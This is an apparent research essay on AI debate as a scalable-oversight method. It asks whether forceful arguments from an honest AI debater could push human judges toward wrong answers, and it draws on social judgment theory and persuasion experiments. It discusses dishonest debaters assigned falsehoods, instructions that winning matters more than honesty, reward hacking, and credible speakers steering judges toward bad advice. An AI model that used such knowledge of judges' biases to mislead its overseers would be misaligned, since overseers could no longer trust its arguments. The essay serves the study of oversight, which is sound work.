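# Do forceful AI debaters push human judges away from the correct answer? Social judgment theory and the boomerang effect in AI debate

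## AI debate, its human judge and what counts as a forceful argument

AI debate is a proposed way to get trustworthy answers from AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, often a person who knows less than either system, decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a training method. Developers commonly train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the systems' answers and the systems are rewarded for highly rated ones. This works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but once the questions get too hard for them, they start to reward answers that only sound right. Debate gives the rater a second expert with a strong incentive to point out the first one's mistakes.

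AI debate depends on how people respond to arguments, which social judgment theory tries to predict. First Look's *Social Judgment Theory*, a textbook summary, credits the theory to the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. According to the theory, the further a message is from a listener's view, the more it changes the listener's mind, until the listener finds the position objectionable. Beyond that point, the message may push the listener the other way, which psychologists call a boomerang. If human judges react this way, an AI system that argues forcefully for the truth could lose to one that argues for a falsehood.

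### How a debate runs

In the simplest version of AI debate, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and then a person reads the exchange and picks the winner. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation, where Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Each new statement changes which answer the judge favors, and the exchange ends when one side has no statement left that it expects to change the judge's mind.

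In the 2018 proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues designed it this way to avoid rewarding debaters for fooling the judge. Experimenters usually assign a correct answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other. Irving and colleagues also did this in their own test, reasoning that if the honest player beats any liar, honesty is the winning strategy and a well-trained system would learn it. The debater assigned the correct answer is called the honest debater and its opponent the dishonest debater, regardless of which answer either system would have chosen itself.

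Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, worked out a protocol that several later studies adapted. The judge gets a question about a science fiction story, with two possible answers, but can't read the story. The debaters can. Before hearing anything, the judge writes down a probability for each answer, which records the judge's prior belief. The debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's, and after that the judge, debater A and debater B take turns. A debater's turn runs to at most 750 characters, of which 250 may be quotations from the story, and the software highlights those so that the judge knows they are genuine. After every round the judge gives new probabilities and either stops or pays a small penalty to go on. The judge's final score is

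log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge ends up giving the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Being confidently wrong costs a great deal under a logarithm, so judges do best by reporting what they really think.

Judges have no prior opinions about science fiction stories, which is an advantage in other respects but a drawback for studying the boomerang effect. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19 and recruited judges with either mainstream or skeptical views of the pandemic. In one transcript, the judge is given the true claim that most patients who recover from the coronavirus will make antibodies. The judge initially thinks it is false, with a confidence of 61 out of 100. Debater A, arguing for "true," cites a report that nearly everyone who caught the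 virus developed antibodies, and adds that the body can keep producing them for decades. Debater B cites a Fudan University study in which some patients had no detectable antibodies. The judge asks whether "decades" is accurate. In the second round, A points to another finding from the Fudan study, which B had mentioned in passing, that 94 percent of the patients had higher antibody levels than uninfected people. After a third round, the judge decides again and gives a new confidence figure.

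Training debaters requires turning the judge's verdict into a number. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) rewarded each speech with the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gave one side r and the other 1 − r, where r is the share of the judge's votes for the first side. It sampled an AI judge eight times per debate, so a six-to-two split gave rewards of 0.75 and 0.25. The second side in that study is a critic that responds to the first side's solution, so it has no assigned answer to defend. Training then makes the better-rewarded kind of speech more likely.

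Both teams used AI judges. Human time is expensive, and Irving and colleagues had already suggested training a model to predict human verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues built such a judge by tuning GPT-4-Turbo on human judgments from earlier debate studies. Human reactions still matter with this kind of judge, because a model that learns to predict people's verdicts can also learn their quirks. If people react against forceful speakers, the model's verdicts may show the same pattern.

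### Why the truth is supposed to win

The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If the claim holds, lies should get caught when a system trains against a copy of itself, and its best policy should be to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

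"AI safety via debate" also offers an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much computation they take. Let H be a judge that can check a statement quickly and return yes or no. Alone, the judge can settle only questions q that H(q) answers directly. With one adviser, the judge can settle any question for which some piece of evidence x passes the check, written ∃x H(q, x). Add an opponent who replies and the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some opening x survives every reply y. Each further round adds another layer to the condition. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, the judge can settle everything in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in long board games and is thought to reach far beyond what H could check unaided. A weak judge can therefore referee very strong players, much as a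 beginner can tell who won a game of Go by counting the score.

The theorem guarantees only that, for any such problem, one can choose a judge for whom best play gives the right answer. Human judges aren't chosen to fit the problem, and they hold opinions before the debate begins. Irving and colleagues list this among their reasons to worry. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. They had in mind belief bias, the habit of grading an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. A boomerang effect would be worse, because Bob's rebuttal would strengthen the judge's belief in the falsehood.

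### Consultancy, the version without an opponent

To test whether the second debater helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and the judge asks questions and decides. To keep the rest as close to debate as they could, Michael and colleagues still showed the judge both possible answers and doubled the consultant's length limit, so the amount of argument per round stayed the same. Researchers compare the two setups on judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer.

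Consultancy represents the worst case of RLHF, in which one expert advises a less knowledgeable human and no one challenges the expert. The consultant is assigned the right and wrong answers equally often, which is probably harsher than real life, since an ordinary AI system may well be right more than half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on bias in human oversight, notes that critics have objected to consultancy as a benchmark and proposed measuring how well a protocol rewards truth-telling over deception. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) studies both assigned consultancy and open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. Arnesen and colleagues added double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither consultant sees the other's speeches, so neither can rebut the other.

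Plain consultancy is useful for studying the boomerang effect because it has one speaker and one listener, as in the situation social judgment theory describes, while debate adds a rival speaker.

### The worry, stated precisely

A debater trained with a reward for winning may argue as forcefully as it can, especially if forceful arguments persuade most judges. Instructions can also create this pressure. Rahman and colleagues told their debaters that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty."

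When a judge begins with the wrong answer, the honest debater has to change the judge's mind, while the dishonest debater only has to keep it from changing. If the judge reacts against forceful arguments, the honest debater's best effort pushes the judge further toward the wrong answer, and the honest debater loses a case it should have won on the evidence.

A forceful argument can also make the honest debater lose without causing a boomerang. Suppose a judge starts out giving the correct answer a 40 percent chance, and a measured case would have raised that to 60. If a forceful case raises it only to 45, the honest debater loses, but the judge has still moved toward the truth. In a boomerang, the honest debater's own argument pushes the judge below 40. Researchers can detect the weaker effect by comparing the forceful speech with a milder one. To detect a boomerang, they need to know what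 the judge believed beforehand, but even that isn't enough in a debate, because the judge may drop below 40 simply because the dishonest debater argued well.

### Four things "forceful" can mean

"Forceful" can refer to an extreme position, a tone of certainty, heated language or strong evidence, and there is no reason to expect a judge to react to all four in the same way. The antibody claim from the COVID-19 debate shows how different they are.

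| What changes | The claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Most people who recover from COVID-19 make antibodies. |
| Extremity of position | Everyone who recovers from COVID-19 makes antibodies, and keeps them for life. |
| Stated certainty | There is no doubt whatsoever that most people who recover from COVID-19 make antibodies. |
| Heat of language | Most people who recover from COVID-19 make antibodies, and it is a disgrace that anyone still quibbles about it. |
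| Strength of evidence | Most people who recover from COVID-19 make antibodies. In one study, 94 percent of patients had higher levels than uninfected people. |

The extreme version makes a stronger claim about antibodies than the plain one, and the stronger claim is false. An honest debater who uses it gives the opponent something to refute. Stating certainty adds a claim about how sure the speaker is and leaves the medical claim unchanged. Irving and colleagues suggested that when an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, debaters could be required to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated that confidence.

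Heated language adds scorn but no information, and it differs from having a strong opinion. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Use Emotion to Persuade, Even When It Could Backfire*, the researcher Matthew Rocklage distinguishes emotional language from language that is simply more positive or negative. If judges only disliked insults, debaters could fix the problem by changing their tone. But debate exists to bring out strong evidence, so judges who recoiled from good evidence would undermine the whole idea.

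These definitions are based on the text of a speech. If a speech counted as forceful because judges felt pushed by it, "forceful speeches put judges off" would be nearly true by definition. *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, an article on method in persuasion research, argues more generally that messages should be defined by their own features and not by the states of mind they produce. Judges may still confuse the categories, for example by taking an angry tone as a sign of an extreme position.

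Experimenters' instructions also tend not to separate heat from certainty. Rahman and colleagues asked their debaters for a "scholarly yet assertive tone," which sounds like low heat and high certainty. They told consultants, but not debaters, that "emotional resonance where appropriate" would count in a speech's favor. The difference is small, but it means the two roles differ in more than whether an opponent is present.

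### How far a debater stands from its judge

Social judgment theory covers only how extreme a message's position is. Its central quantity is discrepancy, which *Attitude change following persuasive communication* describes as the gap between the position a message advocates and the recipient's initial attitude. Discrepancy doesn't depend on how certain or heated the message is, or on the evidence it gives.

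In ordinary persuasion, speakers choose how far their position is from the audience's. A campaigner against traffic can ask people to leave the car at home on Fridays or demand a ban on cars. In AI debate, the experimenter assigns each debater an answer, so the distance depends on the judge's prior belief. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer a probability of p before the debate. The honest debater argues for a probability of 1, which is 1 − p away from the judge, and the dishonest debater argues for 0, which is p away. At p = 0.5 they are equally far from the judge, but at p = 0.2 the honest debater is four times as far away as its opponent. Treating a probability as an attitude is a simplification, but it shows that the honest debater runs the risk of pushing the judge away when the judge starts out wrong.

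In 91 percent of the science fiction debates, the judge's prior was between 45 and 55 percent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) arranged for about half of their judges to begin with a mistaken general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft have never existed. They recorded these beliefs but did not show them to the debaters, so no debater could soften its case for a judge who disagreed with it. Michael and colleagues, by contrast, let debaters see the judge's probabilities.

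A debater chooses how extreme to make its supporting claims, though the rules can narrow the choice. Carro and colleagues required every argument to fit a general stance on the topic. Debater A in the antibody debate was less restricted. Its assigned answer was that most recovered patients make antibodies, but it also claimed that production can last for decades, which the answer did not require. The judge immediately questioned that addition, and Debater B spent much of its second turn attacking it, citing a study in which antibody levels could halve every 73 days.

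## How social judgment theory predicts a listener's response

According to social judgment theory, a listener already holds some position on an issue, called the anchor, and judges every other position by its distance from there. Two people with the same anchor can react differently to the same speech, because one may tolerate a wide range of other views and the other hardly any. Roger Nebergall, a speech professor who worked with Sherif, objected to ordinary attitude tests mainly because a single score shows where someone stands but not which other positions that person would agree with, reject or stay neutral about. Sereno and Mortensen (1970) reprinted his essay in *Foundations of Communications Theory*.

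### The three latitudes

Sherif (1960), in *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, sorted positions by how a person receives them. The latitude of acceptance is the position the person finds most acceptable, together with any others the person also accepts. The latitude of rejection is the most objectionable position, together with any others the person objects to. Whatever remains is the latitude of noncommitment. Carolyn Sherif, Kelly and colleagues (1973), in *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, defined it as the positions a person neither accepts nor rejects, or for any reason doesn't evaluate, when free to leave some unmarked. (Carolyn Sherif was Muzafer's wife and worked with him on the theory.)

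Researchers measure the latitudes by giving people an ordered set of statements. In the month before the 1956 US presidential election, Muzafer Sherif gave 406 students at three universities in the Southwest nine statements, lettered A to I. Statement A said that a Republican victory was absolutely essential to the country's interests, I made the same claim for the Democrats, and E, in the middle, said that it was hard to decide between them. Each student got the list on four sheets. On the first they marked the most acceptable statement, on the second any others they accepted, on the third the most objectionable, and on the fourth any others they objected to. Statements they didn't mark counted as noncommitment.

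Most students who preferred a statement near either end rejected more statements than they accepted. Students in the middle did not show this tendency strongly, and those who chose E, as a group, accepted as many statements as they rejected. Even active campaign workers were reluctant to endorse the most extreme statements, A and I, so strong partisans may hesitate to endorse the most extreme version of their own view.

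Debate researchers collect probabilities and confidence ratings, which show a judge's anchor but not the latitudes around it. A judge who is 61 percent confident that a claim is false might find "probably true" reasonable or outrageous.

### Ego-involvement

The theory attributes that difference to ego-involvement, or how closely a person ties an issue to their identity or commitments. Sherif's example was a Baptist, who says "I am a Baptist" rather than reporting a positive opinion of a particular church. He expected involved people to be choosy about what they accept and quick to reject the rest, so their latitude of rejection widens and their latitude of noncommitment shrinks.

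Gian Sarup, one of Carolyn Sherif's co-authors, tested this on Indian students in the United States. He compared ten committed nationalists with ten students who thought well of India but took no part in Indian affairs. Each student sorted 50 statements about India into as many piles as they liked, then labeled the piles they found acceptable or objectionable. On average, the nationalists rejected 30 statements and left about 4 unjudged, while the less involved students rejected 15 and left 13 unjudged. Both groups liked India, so the gap can't come from one favoring the country and the other opposing it.

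Involvement is harder to separate from extremity in Muzafer Sherif's own studies because all of his highly involved groups also held extreme positions, as Nash (1976) pointed out in *The Effectiveness of Interposing Time Intervals Between Message Segments*, a dissertation on persuading highly involved people. Research on the 1966 Senate race in Texas, described by Carolyn Sherif and colleagues, partly addresses this problem. Among the many voters who were undecided or lukewarm about both candidates, those who were politically active rejected nearly as many positions as committed partisans did, while those who were inactive left most positions unjudged. People can apparently be heavily involved in an issue without holding an extreme view on it.

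Circularity is a worse problem. Sarup went on to classify 67 more students, counting them as highly involved if they rejected more statements than they accepted and left unjudged combined. Nash also identified involved students by the size of their latitude of rejection. This is convenient, but a researcher who defines involvement by wide rejection can't then count it as a finding that involved people reject a lot.

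Raising involvement in the laboratory would avoid this circularity, but the results have been confusing. In one experiment that Nash discusses, Philip Zimbardo told some people that their answers were a good indication of their values and personality. They changed their views more than the others did, although the theory predicts that they would change less. Zimbardo argued that he had made people care about how their answers looked, not about the issue itself. Muzafer Sherif and his main collaborator, Carl Hovland, suggested that a small rise in involvement makes people pay more attention, and so change more, while only a large rise makes them resist. They may have been right, but unless someone measures involvement independently, the theory can fit almost any result.

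It's also unclear whether the judges in AI debates are ego-involved. Sherif used the word "attitude" only for lasting views with some motive behind them, and thought neutral opinions that people form for a laboratory task should be called something else. By that standard, judges in the science fiction debates had no attitude toward the questions they judged, while those in the COVID-19 debates may well have had one.

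### Assimilation and contrast

According to the theory, people also misjudge where other positions lie. They see a position close to their own as closer than it is (assimilation) and a distant one as more distant than it is (contrast). Both ideas come from experiments on physical sensation.

In *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, Sherif, Taub and Hovland (1958) had six male students at the University of Oklahoma lift weights they could not see. The test weights were 55, 75, 93, 109, 125 and 141 grams, and the students rated each one from 1, the lightest, to 6, the heaviest. In the first session they had no standard for comparison, and their ratings spread fairly evenly over the six numbers. In each of nine later sessions they lifted an anchor weight before every test weight, and the experimenter told them to call the anchor a 6. The anchor stayed the same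 within a session but ranged across sessions from 141 grams, equal to the heaviest test weight, to 347 grams. Each student gave 300 judgments a session, or 3,000 in all.

With the 141-gram anchor, the ratings shifted upward, toward the anchor. With more distant anchors, they shifted downward and bunched at the low end of the scale. The sample was small, but all six people showed this pattern with only minor variation. Two follow-ups, with four and three students, used light anchors and found the reverse. Anchors at or just below the lightest test weight shifted the ratings down, toward the anchor, and much lighter anchors shifted them up, away from it.

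The instructions may account for some of the contrast. A student told to call 347 grams a 6 has good reason to give 141 grams a lower number, even if it feels as heavy as it did the day before. This explanation doesn't work for assimilation, because calling a 141-gram anchor a 6 should have left the ratings roughly where they were.

Sherif and colleagues applied the result to opinions in two ways, each with a different anchor. In their opening example, a person who expects peaceful atomic power in five years hears that experts expect it to take at least ten, and revises the estimate to six or seven. Here the experts' estimate is the anchor, and the listener's own view shifts. If an extremely distant estimate from the experts moved the listener's estimate below five, that would be a boomerang. In their discussion, however, the listener's own position is the anchor, as it is in the rest of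 the theory, and the listener shifts where they place other people's statements. The experiment then has no counterpart to a boomerang, because an anchor weight never changes. Nebergall added that an experimenter's weight is a fairly neutral standard, whereas a person's own position is far from neutral.

Sherif nevertheless expected the latitudes and the distortions to work together in persuasion. When the speaker's position is close to the listener's latitude of acceptance, the listener assimilates it and is more open to the argument. Within this range, asking for a larger change produces a larger one. Textbook versions usually extend this pattern through the latitude of noncommitment. Once the speaker's position is in the latitude of rejection, the listener exaggerates the distance, changes their view less, and may move away from the speaker's position. Involved listeners reach that point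 sooner because they reject more positions. Experimenters have disagreed about this pattern, as Sherif noted in *On the Relevance of Social Psychology* (1970). Some found that change keeps growing with distance, while others found that it peaks and then falls.

### The prohibition study

In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Reactions to Communication and Attitude Change* (1957), published a year before the weights paper, Carl Hovland, O. J. Harvey and Muzafer Sherif tested the theory on strongly held opinions. They worked in Oklahoma, where the sale of alcohol was a current political issue. According to *Group processes and communication on the Prohibition Issue* (Jackman and Sherif, 1959), it was the only state that still completely banned the production and sale of liquor.

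Hovland, Harvey and Sherif recruited "drys," who supported the ban, from the Women's Christian Temperance Union, the Salvation Army and strict denominational colleges. The "wets," who opposed it, were personal acquaintances of the experimenters, and there were only 25 of them. A larger group of college students supplied the moderates. The researchers measured everyone's latitudes with nine statements about alcohol. Some time later the participants heard a dry talk, a wet talk or a moderately wet one, and then marked the statements again. These are the shares whose own position moved after the two more extreme talks:

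| Talk | Listeners | Moved toward the talk | Didn't move | Moved away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | Moderates | 52% | 24% | 24% |
| Wet | Drys | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Dry | Moderates | 40% | 33% | 26% |
| Dry | Wets | 24% | 56% | 20% |

Distance clearly made people harder to persuade. About half of the moderates moved toward the wet talk, but little more than a quarter of the drys did. If distance also caused a boomerang, a larger share of the distant listeners should have moved away from the talk. With the wet talk, the shares who moved away were about the same, 24 percent of the moderates and 23 percent of the drys. With the dry talk, the share was slightly lower among the wets than among the moderates, who stood closer to the talk. In all four rows, more people moved toward the talk than away from it.

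The talks may not have caused all the movement away from the speaker's position. Some people give different answers when they fill in the same form twice, even if they hear nothing in between, and about as many could drift one way as the other. Movement away counts as a boomerang only if it exceeds this ordinary drift.

The table doesn't prove that boomerangs don't happen, either. A dry who had already chosen the driest of the nine statements couldn't move any further from the wet talk, so the form may have hidden some hardening of opinion. Nash objected more broadly that the researchers compared existing groups instead of assigning people at random. Temperance campaigners and college students may differ in age, education and dogmatism, any of which could affect how they respond to a talk. He also reported the usual defense, that researchers can't create that degree of involvement in a laboratory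 and have to find people who already have it.

The study gave better support to the claims about perception. Listeners whose views were close to the moderately wet talk tended to see it as close, while drys saw it as wetter than it was and the most committed wets saw it as drier.

### Why contrast doesn't imply a boomerang

Contrast is a mistake about what the speaker is claiming, unlike a boomerang, which is a change in what the listener believes. Suppose a judge doubts that most people who recover from COVID-19 make antibodies, and a debater argues that most of them do. If the judge comes away thinking the debater claimed that every patient does, that is contrast, whether the judge's own estimate rose, fell or stayed the same.

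Even if contrast makes a speaker less persuasive, it can't produce a boomerang by itself. Let d be the actual distance between the speaker's and listener's views, and g(d) the distance the listener perceives. Let f(g(d)) be the resulting change in the listener's view, positive when the listener moves toward the speaker. Contrast means that g(d) is larger than d when d is large, and a boomerang means that f(g(d)) is negative. If f shrinks toward zero as the perceived distance grows but never becomes negative, exaggerating the distance weakens the speaker's effect but cannot reverse it.

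Sherif wrote that a listener who exaggerates the distance between the speaker's position and their own gets annoyed and "may even become more uncompromising" than before. He only suspected that this irritation helps explain boomerang effects. Nash was more confident that boomerangs occur, but he limited them to cases where the speaker asks for an extreme change and a strongly involved listener sees the source as weak. He conceded that attempts to produce a boomerang by manipulating involvement had had "limited and mixed success."

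Contrast can also look like a boomerang on a questionnaire. A judge might rate agreement with a claim at 4 out of 10, then hear a speaker far more enthusiastic than anyone the judge had in mind when choosing that number. Afterward the judge may rate the same view at 3, much as the students gave the same weight a lower rating after lifting a heavy one. Fixed statements reduce this risk because their wording defines each step on the scale. Probabilities with a penalty for error, as in Michael and colleagues' scoring rule, should also help.

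### A version with two thresholds

Later modelers turned the theory into explicit rules. Wander Jager and Frédéric Amblard (2005) simulated how opinions develop in a population whose members influence one another in pairs. In their model, when a listener at position x meets someone at position y, the outcome depends on the discrepancy |y − x| and two thresholds, u and t, with u < t.

| Discrepancy | Change in the listener's position | Corresponding latitude |
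|---|---|---|
| Less than u | μ(y − x), toward the other person | Acceptance |
| Between u and t | 0 | Noncommitment |
| More than t | −μ(y − x), away from the other person | Rejection |

The number μ sets how strongly people influence each other. At μ = 0.25, a listener who accepts the other person's position closes a quarter of the gap, and one who rejects it widens the gap by a quarter. Modelers can represent ego-involvement by lowering the thresholds, so that the listener rejects positions closer to their own. In Jager and Amblard's simulations, the population ended up in agreement, in two camps or in several clusters, depending on the thresholds.

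The rule is cruder than the theory. With μ = 0.25 and t = 5, a listener ignores a speaker who is 4.9 steps away but moves nearly 1.3 steps away from one who is 5.1 steps away, and no real listener is likely to change so abruptly. The movement away also grows with distance, so the most far-fetched speaker has the largest effect. The rule also predicts no movement in the latitude of noncommitment, where textbook versions of the theory predict a good deal of persuasion.

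Cohen (1971), in *Models of Attitude Change in the Passive Communication Paradigm*, wrote several mathematical versions of Sherif's theory. In some of them the boomerang grows with distance, in one it levels off, in another it fades away at great distances, and one has no boomerang. A model can therefore include persuasion that weakens with distance without including a reversal. In Cohen's own experiment, people moved a constant fraction of the way to the position the speaker advocated. He added that social judgment theory could explain this too, provided his participants weren't much involved. Jager and Amblard assumed the movement away in their simulations and did not measure it, so their results don't help to choose among these versions.

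### Two judges and nine statements

The theory's main studies asked people about policies and candidates, while a debate judge decides whether a claim is true. Jackman and Carolyn Sherif (1963), in *Group Process and Communication Patterns in Collective Behavior*, used a task closer to the judge's. Around the time of Oklahoma's 1959 vote to end prohibition, they had 89 committed supporters of prohibition ("drys") and 66 opponents ("wets") mark statements about alcohol on a line from "very true" to "very false." Drys placed 74.5 percent of their ratings of wet statements near the false end, and wets did the same with 72 percent of their ratings of dry statements. Both groups were also cautious about their own side's statements, which drys rated true only 59 percent of the time and wets 52 percent.

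The two sides hardly disagreed, however, about claims anyone could check against common experience, such as the claim that some people regret things they did while drunk. Jackman and Sherif left these claims out of the main analysis because they expected attitudes to distort judgment only where people couldn't establish the facts. This matters for debate because the honest debater's job is to make the facts easier to establish.

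A made-up example shows what the two-threshold rule would mean for a judge. Take the claim that most people who recover from COVID-19 make antibodies, and nine positions on it:

1. Certainly false
2. Almost certainly false
3. Probably false
4. Slightly more likely false than true
5. Equally likely to be true or false
6. Slightly more likely true than false
7. Probably true
8. Almost certainly true
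9. Certainly true

Two judges both start at 3. The first has never given the subject much thought and has thresholds of u = 5 and t = 7. This judge accepts positions 1 to 7, is noncommittal about 8 and 9, and rejects nothing. The second has spent two years arguing about the pandemic and has thresholds of u = 2 and t = 3. This judge accepts only 2, 3 and 4, is noncommittal about 1, 5 and 6, and rejects 7, 8 and 9. With μ = 0.25, a single speech from the honest debater has these effects:

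| Position the debater argues for | Less involved judge ends at | More involved judge ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 9, certainly true | 3 | 1.5 |
| 7, probably true | 4 | 2 |
| 6, slightly more likely true | 3.75 | 3 |
| 4, slightly more likely false | 3.25 | 3.25 |

Arguing for "probably true" works best on the less involved judge, while arguing for "certainly true" achieves nothing. Both positions push the more involved judge away from the correct answer, and "certainly true" pushes them furthest. The mildest position that still favors the correct answer is 6, which does not move this judge. Only a speech for 4 helps, but 4 is on the opponent's side of the question. A single number for each judge's prior belief would not capture these differences, because both judges gave the same number.

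The rule does allow a debater to move the second judge gradually. If the latitudes move with the anchor, speeches for 4, 5, 5 and 6, in that order, would take the judge from 3 to about 4.5 without entering the latitude of rejection. Nash tried this approach on university students who favored smoking marijuana. One group got a message against it all at once, and another got the same message in four weekly parts, each more strongly opposed than the last. Among highly involved students, the gradual version produced more change in how much they expected to smoke over the next four weeks, but their other attitudes to marijuana did not differ significantly between the groups. An honest debater has only a few rounds, and to use this approach it would have to open by arguing that its own answer is probably wrong.

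## Experiments on distance between speaker and listener

Jager and Amblard's rule assumes that people move away from speakers whose opinions are far from their own. Psychologists can test this by varying the distance between a message's position and its audience's while keeping the tone the same. They have run such experiments since the 1950s, and for a long time the results looked contradictory. Much of the disagreement was about whether persuasion weakens at great distances, not whether it reverses, a difference that is easiest to see with formulas.

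### Three possible curves

Let d be the distance between the listener's view and the speaker's, and Δ the change in the listener's view, positive when it moves toward the speaker's. Cohen gave formulas for three relevant curves. The last four columns of the table show Δ as d increases, with α = 0.4, λ = 2 and β = 3.

| Curve | Formula | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Δ = αd | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
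| Inverted U | Δ = αd · λ² / (λ² + d²) | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Boomerang | Δ = αd · (β² − d²) / (β² + 1) | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −1.12 |

On the proportional curve, α is the share of the gap that the listener closes, so a speaker who asks for twice as much change gets twice as much. On the inverted U, persuasion peaks at a distance of λ and then falls toward zero without reaching it. On the last curve, the only one with a boomerang effect, persuasion reaches zero at a distance of β and then turns negative.

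With these values, the inverted U and the boomerang curve give identical results at distances of 1 and 2, so an experimenter who tested only mild disagreements couldn't tell them apart. Finding that persuasion peaks at some distance wouldn't distinguish them either, because both curves have a peak. If the inverted U is right, an honest debater four steps from the judge still gains by speaking, though less than it would at two steps. If the boomerang curve is right, speaking at that distance pushes the judge further away, so the debater would do better to stay silent.

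Debate judges usually give probabilities, which can produce an inverted U even if the judge isn't resisting. Suppose a debater's evidence is four times as likely to turn up if the debater's answer is correct as if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, a judge who starts at 50 percent should go to 80, and one who starts at 20 should go to 50. A judge who starts at 1 percent should reach only about 4. That judge starts furthest from the debater and moves least, but gives the evidence the same weight as the others do.

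Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, rejected Bayes' rule as a description of persuasion and proposed another formula. They required the formula to leave a listener's opinion unchanged when the speaker's opinion is identical to it or has no overlap with it. In their model, a boomerang can occur as an extreme form of confirmation bias, the tendency to handle new information in a way that protects existing beliefs. Only experiments can show whether this happens in people.

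### What counts as evidence of a boomerang

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, defined backlash, their word for a boomerang, by comparing one person in two situations. Let Yᵢ(control) be the opinion that person i would express after getting no information, and Yᵢ(pos) the opinion the same person would express after getting information in favor of a policy. The effect on that person is

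τᵢ = Yᵢ(pos) − Yᵢ(control)

and the person backlashes if τᵢ is below zero. For information against the policy, the sign is reversed.

Researchers can't observe both opinions, because no one can both get the information and not get it. They therefore randomly assign people to groups and compare the groups' average opinions. If opponents of a policy who read evidence for it end up less favorable, on average, than opponents who read nothing, then the evidence caused a backlash in at least some of them.

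Comparing people's answers before and after a message can't replace a control group, because some answers change even without a message. For example, if 100 skeptical judges rate a claim twice and hear nothing in between, perhaps 20 will give a higher rating the second time and 20 a lower one. Another 100 might hear a speech for the claim between ratings, after which 40 raise their rating and 15 lower it. Those 15 shouldn't be counted as boomerangs, because more judges would have lowered their ratings without the speech.

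Random error can also hide a boomerang. A judge whose first answer happens to be more extreme than their real view will tend to give a milder answer the second time, which looks like persuasion by whoever argued the other side. The limits of the scale can hide one too, as in the prohibition study. A judge who first gives the correct answer a 3 percent chance can fall by only 3 points, although under the theory, that judge is among the most likely to boomerang.

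Even a good experiment can't rule out boomerangs entirely. If nine judges each move 10 points toward the speaker and a tenth moves 20 points away, the average is still a gain of 7. Guess and Coppock acknowledge this problem and partly address it by looking separately at the people most likely to react against the message, and by checking whether the message makes opinions more spread out. But a wider spread is only weak evidence of a boomerang, because it also appears when everyone moves toward the speaker and some people move further than others.

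### Speakers people trust and speakers they doubt

Early experiments gave conflicting results on how distance affects persuasion. The 1957 prohibition study found that distance made people harder to persuade. Philip Zimbardo (1960) told students that a close friend disagreed with them, and found that their opinions changed most when the friend's view was furthest from their own.

Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963), in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, tried to reconcile such results using dissonance theory, which holds that people find disagreement uncomfortable and try to end the discomfort. Someone who only reads or hears a message can't argue back, so they can either change their own mind or decide that the speaker isn't worth listening to. A highly credible speaker is hard to dismiss, so opinion change should keep growing with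 the distance between the speaker's position and the listener's. A moderately credible speaker is easier to dismiss when they say something far-fetched, so opinion change should peak and then fall as the distance grows.

The results mostly matched. Nemecek (1985) summarizes them in *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University. With a highly credible source, opinion change rose significantly from small to moderate distances and did not fall significantly at larger distances. With a moderately credible source, opinion change peaked at moderate distances.

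Bochner and Insko (1966) suspected that even a highly credible source would lose its effect if its message were more extreme than those Aronson and colleagues had tested. Their messages recommended between zero and eight hours of sleep a night. According to Nemecek, the curve for the highly credible source was still a straight line by the usual statistical tests. Opinion change dropped sharply at the most extreme recommendation, but the drop does not appear to have been statistically significant. The moderately credible source again changed opinions most at a moderate distance.

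Less change at great distances fits the inverted U, and nothing in Nemecek's account of either experiment suggests that listeners moved away from the speaker's position. But Bochner and Insko's result raises a concern for debate, because a speaker whom people find credible enough can move them a long way toward very bad advice, and a dishonest debater could benefit from that as much as an honest one.

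Nemecek had a different objection to these experiments. When a researcher makes a message more extreme, it moves further from what the listener believes, but usually also further from what the listener expected the speaker to say. If m is the message, a the listener's attitude and mₑ the expected message, then changing m changes both the discrepancy, m − a, and the surprise, m − mₑ.

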